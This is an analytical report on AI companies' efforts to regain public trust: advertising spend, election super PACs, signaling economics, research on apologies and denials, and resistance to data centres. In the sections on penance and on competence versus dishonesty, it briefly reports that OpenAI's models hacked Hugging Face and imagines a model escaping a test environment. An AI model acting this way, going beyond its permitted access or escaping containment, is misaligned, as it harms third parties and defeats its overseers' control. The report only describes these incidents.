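BP's corporate advertising gave the most protection in areas with many hybrid cars, green buildings, Sierra Club members and donors to the Green Party, though this result comes from the simpler comparison. Environmentalists had apparently believed the campaign's message, and it doesn't seem to have backfired among them, even though they had the most reason to feel deceived.

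Barrage and colleagues found no sign that advertising protected BP's sales. Perhaps stations in areas with less advertising kept their customers by cutting prices further. The sales data also covered only drivers who paid with a company fleet card, who may care less about brand than drivers spending their own money. A rougher comparison suggested a more lasting benefit. BP's share of petrol stations fell by about 6% after the spill in areas where it had advertised little, presumably because some owners switched to another brand, but there was no detectable fall where it had advertised heavily.

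A driver who distrusts BP may still buy its petrol because its pump is the nearest. The advertising didn't protect BP from the law either. In 2012 the company pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and agreed to pay $4 billion to settle the criminal case.

The timing also limits what AI companies can learn from the study. BP had spent eight years building goodwill before the spill, whereas Gavin Baker wants the AI industry to make its positive case after the public has come to distrust it. The study offers a little evidence on that situation too, because BP ran more advertisements during the spill, including an apology. Sales were slightly higher where it ran more of them, but the link was weak and BP had again chosen where to run them.

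The advertising helped a company that didn't deserve it. A national commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP and its contractors, some of which had saved them time and money, so drivers who blamed bad luck were wrong. Barrage and colleagues conclude that a firm may have reason to advertise environmental responsibility without investing in it. This is good evidence for Baker's view that messaging matters, but it should worry anyone who has to rely on an AI company's message.

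### What AI companies have bought

AI companies now advertise on a scale comparable to BP's. Marketing Brew (2026) published estimates by the measurement firm iSpot of what five of them spent on American television, excluding streaming. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Company | All of 2025 | 1 January to 20 April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google (AI products) | 190.5 | 81.7 |
| Meta | 65.7 | 64.2 |
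| OpenAI | 65.5 | 64.9 |
| Microsoft | 61.1 | 34.4 |
| Anthropic | 16.5 | 21.1 |

Together they spent about $266 million in less than four months, compared with $399 million in all of 2025. Anthropic spent the least but was the only one that had already passed its 2025 total. It was buying more television advertising than ever when its CEO, Dario Amodei, dismissed the idea of a "glitzy marketing campaign" in August, though he might fairly reply that a commercial showing tombstones is not positive spin.

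Nicole Greene, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, described the spending as an "ad blitz to build trust". Some of it surely has that aim, but companies also advertise chatbots to get people to use them, and the iSpot totals don't separate the two aims. Marketing Brew reports a larger figure: brands spent $1.3 billion on digital advertisements for AI-related products up to May, 48% more than a year earlier. This figure is even less useful as a measure of image-building because it includes every company with an AI feature to sell, including health and wellness firms.

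AI companies have also hired marketing executives to manage their reputations. According to Digiday's *AI companies are staffing up for a reputation fight*, Microsoft's AI division recruited Pinterest's Andréa Mallard as its chief marketing officer in January, a week after the chipmaker Nvidia appointed its first. Digiday interpreted the appointments as an admission that the industry could no longer rely on its products for its reputation.

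Most of the brand campaigns appeal to emotion. Google's commercial for the Super Bowl, where 30 seconds of airtime cost around $8 million, showed a mother and son using its Gemini model to picture their new home. In June OpenAI turned to nostalgic advertisements, which MediaPost's *OpenAI Embraces Retro Ads To Humanize AI Ahead Of IPO* (2026) linked to the company's possible public offering.

Meta's July campaign was the purest example of persuasive messaging. "We're betting on people, and we like those odds," Meta said, according to Hall (2026), in *Meta bets on people in a wildly optimistic AI promo*. Meta also promised that its intention would never change, even as the technology did. The public's complaint may well be about Meta's intentions, in which case a promise to keep them is unlikely to help. Bell (2026), in *Meta's pro-AI ad campaign is conspicuously light on AI*, objected that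 the company wanted people to reject gloom about AI without telling them why they should.

Meta's campaign is close to what Baker asked for, but a stronger one would tell people something specific that they could verify. Meta's conveyed a mood instead, so if it failed to change opinion, that wouldn't show that a more informative campaign would fail too.

Some of the industry's goodwill projects are harder to class as messaging. Meta is opening an academy to train tradespeople to build data centres, Anthropic's Claude Corps places young people in non-profits, and OpenAI and Microsoft are training teachers to use AI. J.B. Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen treats them all as public relations. He argues in *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz* (2026) that no fellowship, academy or "glossy public opinion campaign" can repair years of broken promises, and that the companies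 have mistaken an accountability problem for an image problem.

Branch allows that the programmes may benefit some workers, charities and teachers, which outsiders could measure. But he doubts that they address the conduct people were complaining about. A free course for electricians does nothing for an illustrator who thinks a company took her work. Branch asserts that the programmes can't repair trust, but he has no data on whether they do.

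### How people receive the messages

Only the spending is public for nearly all of this activity. AI advertising has no equivalent of the BP study, but researchers could do one. The advocacy group Build American AI began its campaign for data centres in three states, so researchers could compare opinion there with opinion in similar states, before and after the campaign began.

There is only scattered evidence about how audiences react. Marketing Brew reported that consumers' response to the AI commercials at the Super Bowl was "sharply negative". That counts against the commercials, but people may complain about an advertisement and still like the brand a month later.

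ContentGrip's *AI trust is rising, but corporate AI messaging is losing attention* reports on a survey by CARMA, a firm that analyses media coverage. In the survey, 59% of respondents said companies exaggerate their use of AI and rely on buzzwords, and 44% said they pay less attention to a message if it mentions AI. These answers are about companies in general, from a bank that calls its app "AI-powered" to the firms that build the models, so they don't measure distrust of OpenAI or Anthropic. But AI companies have to address the same public, and they can hardly avoid mentioning AI.

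The same research found that trust in AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 30% in 2026. This is weak evidence that any particular campaign worked, because the rise is small and the survey covered several countries and asked about the technology rather than the companies. People also used AI more over the same year, and ContentGrip prefers that explanation, saying the public is getting used to AI faster than to the way companies talk about it.

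CARMA's respondents tended to connect trust with understanding how AI systems work and make decisions, so there seems to be an audience for informative messages. That audience may not want to hear them from chief executives. CARMA found that executives generate some of the most favourable coverage of AI but are trusted less on the subject than academics. However, the source of a message hardly mattered in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, so academics may be no more persuasive even if people say they prefer them.

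Meanwhile, news coverage has moved against the industry. *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026) reports CARMA's review of 3,481 articles from the third quarter of 2026, in which fear overtook excitement for the first time, by 38% to 32%. Blaming the advertising for this would be unfair, because the quarter included the Hugging Face hack and a departing Anthropic researcher's warning of extinction, which the press would have covered regardless of any advertising.

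### Money in elections

The industry's largest attempt at persuasion has been political. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a new network of super PACs called Leading the Future. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network had $100 million to support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding AI back. The network wants light regulation under one set of national rules.

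By April the network claimed that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed, a project that tracks technology companies' political money, counts $75.1 million raised by the network's PACs. Some of the difference may be money raised by Build American AI, a group in the same network that doesn't have to name its donors.

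Anthropic has funded the other side. WYSU (2026) reports that in February it announced $20 million for Public First Action, a non-profit that opposes blocking state AI laws unless adequate federal safeguards replace them. The company said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines". Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) adds that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending its money on elections, but that Amodei himself gave $1 million to the connected super PAC network, Public First. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts political giving to both sides by AI developers and a few leading individuals at more than $180 million before the November elections. Campaign Legal Center wants tighter limits on money in politics, including for donors who favour regulation.

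The biggest contest between the two networks was a Democratic primary for a New York seat in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but this was not a clear success for Leading the Future because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. An observer quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that Leading the Future hadn't celebrated, and supposed the group knew it wasn't responsible for the result.

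In the general election, its largest spending in a competitive race was for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the spending for Graham at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million. The table adds some smaller races reported by White and a Texas primary covered by The Texas Tribune (2026).

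| Contest | Who spent, and how much | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, $8.1m against Bores; Public First, about $15m for him | Bores lost |
| Texas congressional seat, Republican primary | Leading the Future, $372,000 for Chris Gober | Gober won |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1m to $4.8m for Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary; the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost the general election |
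| Colorado 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, for Roger Marshall, part of $81,000 in AI money | Marshall lost |

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress over the whole election cycle. Chow (2026) judged in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the groups favouring faster AI development had struggled to turn their money into victories. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

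Altman was probably right, but the results are poor evidence of whether persuasion works. A super PAC can get almost any win rate it likes by choosing its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future. Fairshake boasted of backing the winner in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

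A funded candidate's loss is just as hard to interpret. Democrats took control of Congress in November, and many Republicans who had received no money from AI companies lost too. Graham might have done worse without the money. Finding out would require a natural experiment like the one BP's researchers found in the election calendar, where chance decided which districts saw the advertisements.

Besides, many of these advertisements weren't about AI. The one for Gober in Texas called him a "MAGA warrior" and a "Trump conservative", and its closest reference to AI was his support for investing in technology to "defeat China". It taught voters nothing about AI companies and gave them no reason to trust them more. The sponsors were trying to elect a friendly congressman, who can be very useful to a company the public dislikes, and they may have succeeded. The Kansas advertisement did promote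 AI, while warning that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. Its candidate lost, but the advertisement had so little money behind it that we can learn almost nothing from the result.

The spending may also have hurt the industry by giving opponents something to campaign against. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in a state Senate race that he won. But Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found in July that candidates weren't clearly winning or losing on AI alone, and a few races in either direction don't disprove that.

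Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers he spoke to thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become, though some of their caution may just be the crypto strategy of backing safe winners. According to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million because it had become "so much of a distraction". The crypto strategy doesn't explain that decision as well.

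## What makes a promise or an action believable

An AI company can advertise good intentions whether or not it has them. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and their work supports only a limited version of "actions speak louder than words", because some statements are informative and an expensive action can be as uninformative as a slogan.

### When words are enough

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it puts the same burden on the speaker whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard account. In its model, an informed sender reports to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. If their interests differ a little, the sender can still convey information, but only roughly, by dividing the range of possible facts into bands and revealing only which band the truth lies in.

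Suppose a company knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, while the public thinks every score is equally likely. The company wants the public to believe the score is 10 points higher than it is, but no more than that, because customers who expect too much will be angry later. Announcing an exact figure would be useless, because the public would subtract 10 from it, so the company would add another 10, and so on.

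But the company can credibly say whether its score is above or below 30. The public assumes a score of about 15 when it hears "below 30" and about 65 when it hears "above 30." A company with a true score of 30 wants the public to believe 40, which is 25 points from either, so it has no reason to prefer one report over the other. Companies with lower scores do better with 15 and those with higher scores do better with 65, so none gains by lying. If the company wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, even this rough report would not be credible.

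According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, talk can reveal everything when two sides want the same thing, but it reveals nothing when their interests are exactly opposed. An AI company and its users share many interests. The company has little reason to lie about which languages its chatbot handles, for example, because disappointed users will leave. But most companies would like to look as careful as possible about safety, whatever the truth is, and would choose whichever statement achieved that. Their statements are therefore least informative about safety, where the public most needs to rely on them.

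By the same reasoning, people should give more weight to a statement that hurts the person making it. Gavin Baker says Dario Amodei's warnings hurt the industry's business and, if so, that is a reason to think Amodei means them. Andrew Ng suspects such warnings are hype, in which case they do the companies little harm and are weak evidence of sincerity.

Few corporate statements are pure cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and facts that outsiders can verify at the other. A company can withhold verifiable facts but can't lie about them, and even its silence is informative, because a company with good test results would publish them. A claim in a share prospectus falls in between, since investors can sue if it is false. Meta's promise in July that its intention would never change is very close to cheap talk, because it is hard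 to imagine how anyone would catch Meta breaking it.

### When an action separates honest companies from dishonest ones

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how an action can be more convincing than a statement. Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see how much education she has. If education comes more easily to productive people, a degree can identify them even if they learned nothing useful from it.

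*Signaling, Screening, and Information* sets up the model with two groups of people. A year of education costs one group c₁ dollars and the other c₂, where c₂ is smaller and the cost includes effort as well as fees. Suppose employers pay W dollars more to anyone with e years of education. The degree separates the groups if

c₂ × e < W < c₁ × e

because the extra pay then covers the cost for one group and not for the other.

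An act separates honest companies from dishonest ones when it costs an honest company less than the public's trust is worth, and costs a dishonest company more. Economists call such an act a costly signal. The name is slightly misleading, because the signal depends on the difference in cost between the two.

Two hypothetical AI companies would each gain $200 million from the public's trust, but only one means to keep its safety promises. If people believed a $50 million advertising campaign, each company would come out $150 million ahead by buying it. Both would therefore buy it, and the public couldn't use it to tell which company was sincere. A more expensive campaign wouldn't help, because both companies would still buy it at $190 million and neither would at $210 million.

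Now suppose each can hire an independent auditor for $50 million instead. The honest company risks no penalty and still gains $150 million. The dishonest company pays the same fee and also runs a 60% risk of a $400 million penalty, an expected cost of $240 million. It can expect to lose $90 million (200 − 50 − 240), so it doesn't hire one. A company that volunteers for this audit therefore shows, even before the audit starts, that it is the honest one.

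Whether a promise is believable depends on how likely the auditor is to catch a cheat. The table varies that likelihood and keeps the fee and the penalty fixed. Dollar amounts are in millions.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Cheat's expected penalty | Cheat's expected gain or loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | +150 |
| 20% | 80 | +70 |
| 37.5% | 150 | 0 |
| 60% | 240 | −90 |
| 90% | 360 | −210 |

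If the auditor catches fewer than 37.5% of cheats, dishonest companies volunteer for audits too, so volunteering isn't evidence of honesty. Passing the audit is still weak evidence. If half of all companies are honest and the auditor catches 30% of cheats, 59% of the companies that pass are honest.

These figures assume that the cheat has already collected the $200 million by the time the auditor catches it. If early discovery also cost it that money, the audit would work at any detection rate above 25%. An audit can also fail because trust becomes more valuable. If trust were worth $1 billion, the cheat would come out $550 million ahead even if the auditor caught it every time. Investors value the largest AI companies at hundreds of billions of dollars or more, so a penalty that looks severe may not deter them.

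A company that refuses an audit may still be honest. An auditor who wrongly condemned honest companies 10% of the time would cost each of them $40 million on average, and a less accurate auditor could lead them to refuse audits.

Publicity matters for audits too. If only a quarter of the public hears about the audit and understands it, and the gain shrinks in proportion, the honest company earns $50 million, just enough to cover the fee. If the public can't tell an audit that catches 60% of cheats from one that catches 5%, both earn the same trust, and a cheat will prefer the weaker one. A company that wants credit for a demanding audit therefore has to explain why it is demanding.

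### When advertising is itself a signal

The $50 million campaign in the example revealed nothing because it paid off equally for both companies. *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1984) models a situation in which the payoffs differ. According to the summary in *A Dynamic Model of Brand Choice* (Erdem, Keane and Sun, 2008), makers of good products get more repeat sales, so each new customer gained through advertising is worth more to them over the long run.

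Suppose one company makes a good product, another makes a bad one, and a $50 million advertising campaign would bring either company $30 million in first purchases. Customers who like the good product spend another $60 million on it, while those who try the bad one never return. The maker of the good product ends up $40 million ahead and the maker of the bad one loses $20 million, so only the maker of the good product would advertise. The visible expense persuades customers, and the content of the advertisement hardly matters. The argument fails if the bad product is so cheap to make that first purchases alone pay for the campaign.

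The AI companies' spending on television advertising gives people some reason to try their chatbots, but no reason to believe what the companies say about safety. People who use a chatbot for a month find out whether it is useful, but not how carefully its maker tested it, so a careless company with a good chatbot recovers its advertising costs as easily as a careful one.

Economic models describe what people would believe if they thought hard about a speaker's motives, but people often don't, so they are less suspicious than the models predict. BP's advertising protected its prices after the Gulf spill, even though a careless oil company could buy the same advertisements as easily as a careful one. Researchers have to run experiments to learn what people actually believe.

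### Apologies, denials and penance

Most of the relevant experiments deal with trust that has already been damaged, which is roughly the AI industry's position. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed 200 students a filmed job interview with an accountant. The recruiter tells her that former colleagues say she filed an incorrect tax return. In some versions they say she didn't know the tax rules, a failure of competence, and in others that she did it deliberately, a failure of integrity. She then either apologises and says it won't happen again, or denies the accusation and blames office politics.

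In a second experiment, 444 students saw the same interviews and then read a ruling from the state accountancy board that either found her guilty or cleared her. The table shows the students' average willingness to hire her, on a seven-point scale.

| Accusation | Evidence | She apologised | She denied it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Didn't know the rules | Hearsay only | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Did it deliberately | Hearsay only | 3.57 | 4.45 |
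| Didn't know the rules | Found guilty | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Did it deliberately | Found guilty | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Didn't know the rules | Cleared | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Did it deliberately | Cleared | 4.38 | 5.67 |

Students who had only hearsay to go on preferred the accused woman to apologise for ignorance but deny dishonesty. Their ratings of her integrity differed more sharply. When she was accused of dishonesty, she scored 2.73 if she apologised and 4.39 if she denied it.

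Kim and colleagues attribute this to how people interpret single events. One home run shows that a batter can hit home runs, and a later miss doesn't change that. But people take one embezzlement as a sign that someone is dishonest, and years of honest bookkeeping afterwards do little to change that judgment, since a dishonest person would also behave well while others were watching. An apology for incompetence therefore admits a forgivable fault, while an apology for dishonesty confirms that the person is dishonest.

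In this experiment, a denial of a few sentences apparently repaired most of the damage done by an accusation of dishonesty. In a pilot study, students' willingness to hire fell from 4.84 to 2.00 when they heard the accusation. In the main study, it was 4.45 after the denial. The comparison is rough because the pilot used other students and stopped the film straight after the accusation, but it is some evidence that talk can restore trust.

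When the board found the job candidate guilty of deliberate misfiling, the students were much less willing to hire her if she had falsely denied it than if she had apologized. But they rated her integrity about the same (2.72 after a denial, 2.63 after an apology). The researchers feared that the penalty for a false denial was too small to discourage one.

In *Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression*, Dirks, Kim and colleagues (2011) ran four experiments on whether substantive responses work better than words. They studied penance, in which the wrongdoer suffers a penalty, and regulation, which makes it harder to offend again. According to *Regaining trust after a transgression* (2011), a University of Southern California press release, participants in two of the experiments played a game with a virtual partner who at some point kept all the money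 they had earned together. The other two experiments concerned a fictional chief executive who asked employees to take a pay cut and then broke a promise to give up his own dividends.

Penance, regulation and apologies could all restore trust, but only to the extent that people took them as evidence of repentance. In some cases a convincing apology did more than preventive measures or promised compensation, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only conduct matters. This also differs from the economists' account, in which observers judge an act by how much a dishonest actor would have lost by doing it, regardless of whether anyone is sorry.

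The two accounts agree that an act is less convincing when it is forced. Peter Kim, one of the researchers, gives the example of Anthony Weiner, the congressman who resigned in 2011 after a sexting scandal. Kim argues that the resignation couldn't restore trust because Weiner had no choice, and that it would have been far more effective if people had seen it as self-imposed. An economist would say that a penalty reveals nothing about a person's type if everyone in that position has to accept it.

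OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face. People can treat the pause as penance if they think OpenAI chose it out of regret, but those who think it had no alternative will give it little credit.

A rule that a company fought against can still protect the public, but it doesn't improve anyone's opinion of the company. If regulators enforce the rule well, people have less need to trust the company's word.

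### From people to companies

All of this might apply only to individuals. Ferrin, Cooper and colleagues (2018), in *Heads will roll!*, point out that a company, unlike a person, can dismiss whoever is responsible, and its board can act when its chief executive won't. They tested two responses to a chief executive's misconduct, in which the board either fired him or made him apologise and accept a personal penalty. According to *How companies can restore trust after CEO misconduct*, 87 university students watched videos and read newspaper articles about the case.

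Both responses affected trust in the company as well as in the executive. The effect on the executive depended on whether he seemed repentant and whether people saw him as separate from the rest of the leadership, but neither perception explained the change in trust in the company. With 87 participants, the researchers might easily have missed a modest effect, but the result is a reason for caution about treating a company as if it could be sorry in the way a person can.

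The finding about denial seems to carry over. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, gave 282 students in Sweden news stories about a fictional energy company, Renergi, whose executives had allegedly bribed foreign officials. In some stories the evidence was weak, and in others it included hidden-camera footage of an official taking the money. The company then either admitted the bribery and apologised or flatly denied it.

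When the evidence was weak, readers rated the company's integrity at 3.59 out of 7 after a denial and 2.44 after an apology. Denial still scored higher when there was footage, 3.16 to 2.43, although the researchers had expected the reverse. The footage did nearly eliminate denial's advantage in readers' willingness to rely on the company.

Readers considered the footage strong but not conclusive evidence, and they answered within minutes, before any court or journalist could expose the denial as a lie. Most were Swedish, and Swedes are unusually trusting of other people and of their courts. Every group heard a response from the company, so the experiment can't show whether either response was better than silence.

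Scenario studies may underrate denial. In *We Can't Go on Together with Suspicious Minds*, Reinders Folmer, De Cremer and colleagues found that people who actually received a denial after a possible offence trusted the other party more than people who only imagined receiving one. *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery* compared six ways organisations try to win back customers and found that apology and denial, which are both only words, were the most effective.

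The best evidence on the other side is *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019), which studied 1.5 million Uber riders in the United States whose trips had taken longer than the app predicted. Without an apology, riders who had a late trip spent 5–10% less on Uber afterwards than they otherwise would have. The researchers randomly varied whether a rider got an apology by email, how Uber worded it, and whether it came with a $5 coupon.

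When Uber apologized for a late trip without offering a coupon, the apology had little effect and sometimes made things worse. An apology with a coupon increased later spending by enough to cover the coupon, and the researchers could still detect the benefit three months later. The coupon helped more right after a bad trip than at a random time, so it was more than a discount. Repeated apologies backfired after several late trips, especially if Uber had promised to do better, apparently because a promise raises the standard by which customers judge the next trip.

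Three of the four researchers worked for Uber at the time, and the study measured spending, not trust. A late taxi is also a small failure of competence that every rider can see. Still, the study involved a real company with something to lose, and it followed customers for months.

Timing may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Kim and Fuoli and their colleagues asked for opinions almost immediately, while a confident statement was fresh and before events could test it. Halperin and colleagues found that any benefit from words alone faded quickly. A company may well do best by talking during a week of bad headlines, but see no benefit from it a few months later.

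Trust in an AI company also depends a lot on whether people see its failures as incompetence or dishonesty. The accountant's tax return was the same in every version of the film, and only the explanation changed. When an AI model escapes a test environment, its maker will want people to see it as a technical mistake, and critics will say the company knew the risk and went ahead.

The same distinction exposes a gap in Amodei's argument that "actually curing cancer" would restore trust. A cure would be excellent evidence of competence, because a company with weak technology couldn't produce one. But a company that cured cancer could still conceal an accident. If people mainly doubt the industry's honesty, a cure may not reassure them much.

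### Who gets the credit and the blame

People who can't tell AI companies apart may give the entire industry some of the credit for one company's honesty, so the honest company may collect less than the $200 million assumed in the audit example. Economists call it reputation spillover when one company's good conduct or failure changes what people think of the others.

Suppose one of five companies pays $50 million for an audit, and the public responds with $200 million worth of extra trust, spread evenly among all five. Each company gains $40 million, so the one that paid for the audit loses $10 million overall, while its four competitors gain without doing anything. An honest company may therefore skip an audit that would have been worth far more to the industry than it cost.

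Blame spreads in the same way. If an accident costs the five companies $500 million in lost trust, the one that caused it bears only $100 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $150 million to prevent the accident, although doing so would leave the industry $350 million better off. Spillover makes good conduct less profitable and carelessness cheaper, even if every customer is rational.

A company's failures probably affect trust in its whole industry more than its good conduct does. If people judge an industry as they judged the accountant, they will treat one company's dishonesty as strong evidence against all of them, but may suspect that an honest company is only on its best behaviour. None of the experiments above tested this, though Fuoli and colleagues came close by asking readers how much they distrusted corporations in general. Each extra point of distrust, on a seven-point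 scale, lowered willingness to rely on Renergi by about a tenth of a point and had no detectable effect on ratings of its integrity. The effect was small, but these readers had just learned a good deal about one named company, whereas people who know almost nothing about the AI firms have little besides stereotypes to judge them by.

Distrust of one company can also help its competitors, since customers who leave may switch to them. A careful company therefore has a reason to make the public see it as different from the rest, so that it keeps the credit for its own conduct and avoids blame for theirs. It can do this by pointing to things that outsiders can check or, with less effort, by implying that its competitors are dangerous.

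Companies can adopt a common standard, as chemical manufacturers did with a joint programme, so that they share both the cost of good conduct and the credit for it. The group has to catch and punish members that ignore the standard. Otherwise, careless companies have the most to gain from joining, because they get the group's good name without spending what it takes to meet the standard.

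## Data centres: what companies offered and how communities answered

AI companies can sell chatbots to people who distrust them, but they need a local council's permit to build a data centre. Data centres are therefore the clearest case of public hostility costing the industry money. Companies have responded with advertising and a new name for the buildings, but also with large payments and some changes to how they do business.

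### Where residents can stop a project

A developer usually wants a large site near a high-voltage power line, which often means farmland. Zoning rules limit what can be built there, so the developer has to ask the town council or county board to rezone the site or grant a special permit. The council or board normally holds a public hearing before it votes. Residents have more influence over this decision than at any other stage, because a handful of local politicians make it and many of them will need residents' votes at the next election.

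Opponents can also act before anyone proposes a project. They can press the council for a moratorium, which halts all applications while the council writes new rules. Where state law allows, they can collect signatures to put a measure on the ballot. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) tracks votes on bans, limits on how much power a site may use, rezoning, and requirements that voters approve a project. It also tracks advisory votes, which show a council what voters think but don't bind it.

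Residents have less say over electricity bills and taxes. A state commission approves the rates of most private utilities, so it decides how much of the cost of a new power station is added to household bills. Local governments usually negotiate property tax breaks, while state legislatures decide whether to exempt a data centre's computers from sales tax. The zoning board may be the only body that a family angry about these costs can influence, so the family may oppose a building there mainly because of its effect on their electricity bill.

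Secrecy has made these fights worse. *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money*, an Associated Press report (Levy and Huamani, 2026), describes how companies had local officials sign non-disclosure agreements and used code names and hired developers to conceal their own involvement. Residents might hear nothing about a project until it appeared on a board's agenda. By then they had missed most of the bargaining over its terms and could do little but oppose it. Anita Verma-Lallian, who develops data centres in Arizona, told the AP that the practice "raises people's suspicion as to what's truly happening".

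### What the opposition has cost

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the security consultancy 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) puts the total for all of 2025 at $156 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 during the first quarter of 2026.

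The $130 billion total overstates the industry's losses because it combines delayed projects with cancelled ones, and a developer who moves to the next county loses time and some money but not the whole value of the building. Data Center Watch also sells detailed versions of its reports, so it has some interest in the problem looking large. But even a modest fraction of $130 billion would be a serious cost. For comparison, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend more than $600 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly on American data centres.

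According to *Big Tech’s charm offensive to get data centres built* (Stan, 2026), opposition has been strongest in Michigan and Georgia, where it has stalled 17 projects. More than 50 Michigan communities have passed or proposed moratoriums. State legislators filed over 300 data centre bills in the first six weeks of the year, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused permits for up to a year for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more, enough power for very roughly 50,000 homes. Pennsylvania's governor set conditions on new sites by executive order.

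Voters were even more hostile. *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 restrictions won 43 of 44 local contests in ten states, with an average of 75% in favour. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 41 contests, and restrictions won all but one. Ohio alone had 21. The table gives some of Trapnell's results.

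| Place | What voters decided |
| --- | --- |
| Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Ohio | Banned data centres |
| Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | Banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts |
| Illinois, seven measures | Backed a moratorium or other restrictions, or voted against allowing data centres |
| One community in Wisconsin | Required voter approval for any development costing over $450 million |
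| Eldorado Valley Transfer Area, Nevada | Rejected a proposal to allow data centres |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Rejected extra reviews for industrial developments, including data centres |

Harwood is the exception, but its vote is weak evidence of attitudes to data centres. Voters rejected an extra layer of review that would have applied to industry in general, so some may simply have disliked bureaucracy.

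The questions behind the 75% average mostly reached the ballot in places where people were already worried about data centres, so the average doesn't measure national opinion. But broader surveys give similar numbers. An October poll by Bowling Green State University found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, and Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area.

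Advertising didn't prevent these defeats. Build American AI chose Ohio and Wisconsin as two of the first three states for its campaign defending data centres, but restrictions won every contest in both. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, says it spent more than $10 million on advertisements in ten states. The votes might have been even more lopsided without the advertising.

Construction will slow but not stop. Curi reports that analysts consider about 60% of the capacity planned for 2028 at risk of delay, and that the next governor of Texas has promised to keep a moratorium in place until the legislature passes reforms. But labour unions are among the strongest supporters of data centres, and Virginia, which has more of them than any other state, has an entirely Democratic government.

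### What the companies offered

Microsoft and OpenAI made the first large pledges in January, and most of the rest came between August and early November. The table lists the main offers from easiest to hardest for someone outside the company to enforce. It draws on Levy and Huamani, Curi, and The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026).

| Subject | What the companies offered | Who could enforce it |
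| --- | --- | --- |
| Power costs | Microsoft and OpenAI: to keep the costs of their data centres off household bills | Utility regulators, once they write the terms into a rate |
| Property tax | Google: to pay full tax on land and buildings at new campuses. Microsoft: to give up a couple of local tax breaks | Local governments, which can refuse to grant the break |
| Payments to communities | Amazon: $1 billion over five years. Meta: $1 billion in the coming years. Google: local investments reaching $1 billion by the end of 2027. OpenAI: tens of millions of dollars | Nobody, unless a town gets the payment written into a contract |
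| Energy and water use | Amazon: to disclose more about both | Nobody, unless a law or permit requires the figures |
| Secrecy | Amazon, Google and Microsoft: to stop requiring officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Meta: to review its use of them | Nobody, though an official could refuse to sign |

Microsoft's pledge on power is the best designed of these. The company said it would ask utilities and regulators to set rates for its AI data centres that cover the full cost of new generation, transmission and grid upgrades. Once a commission sets such a rate, Microsoft has to pay it, whether or not the pledge was sincere.

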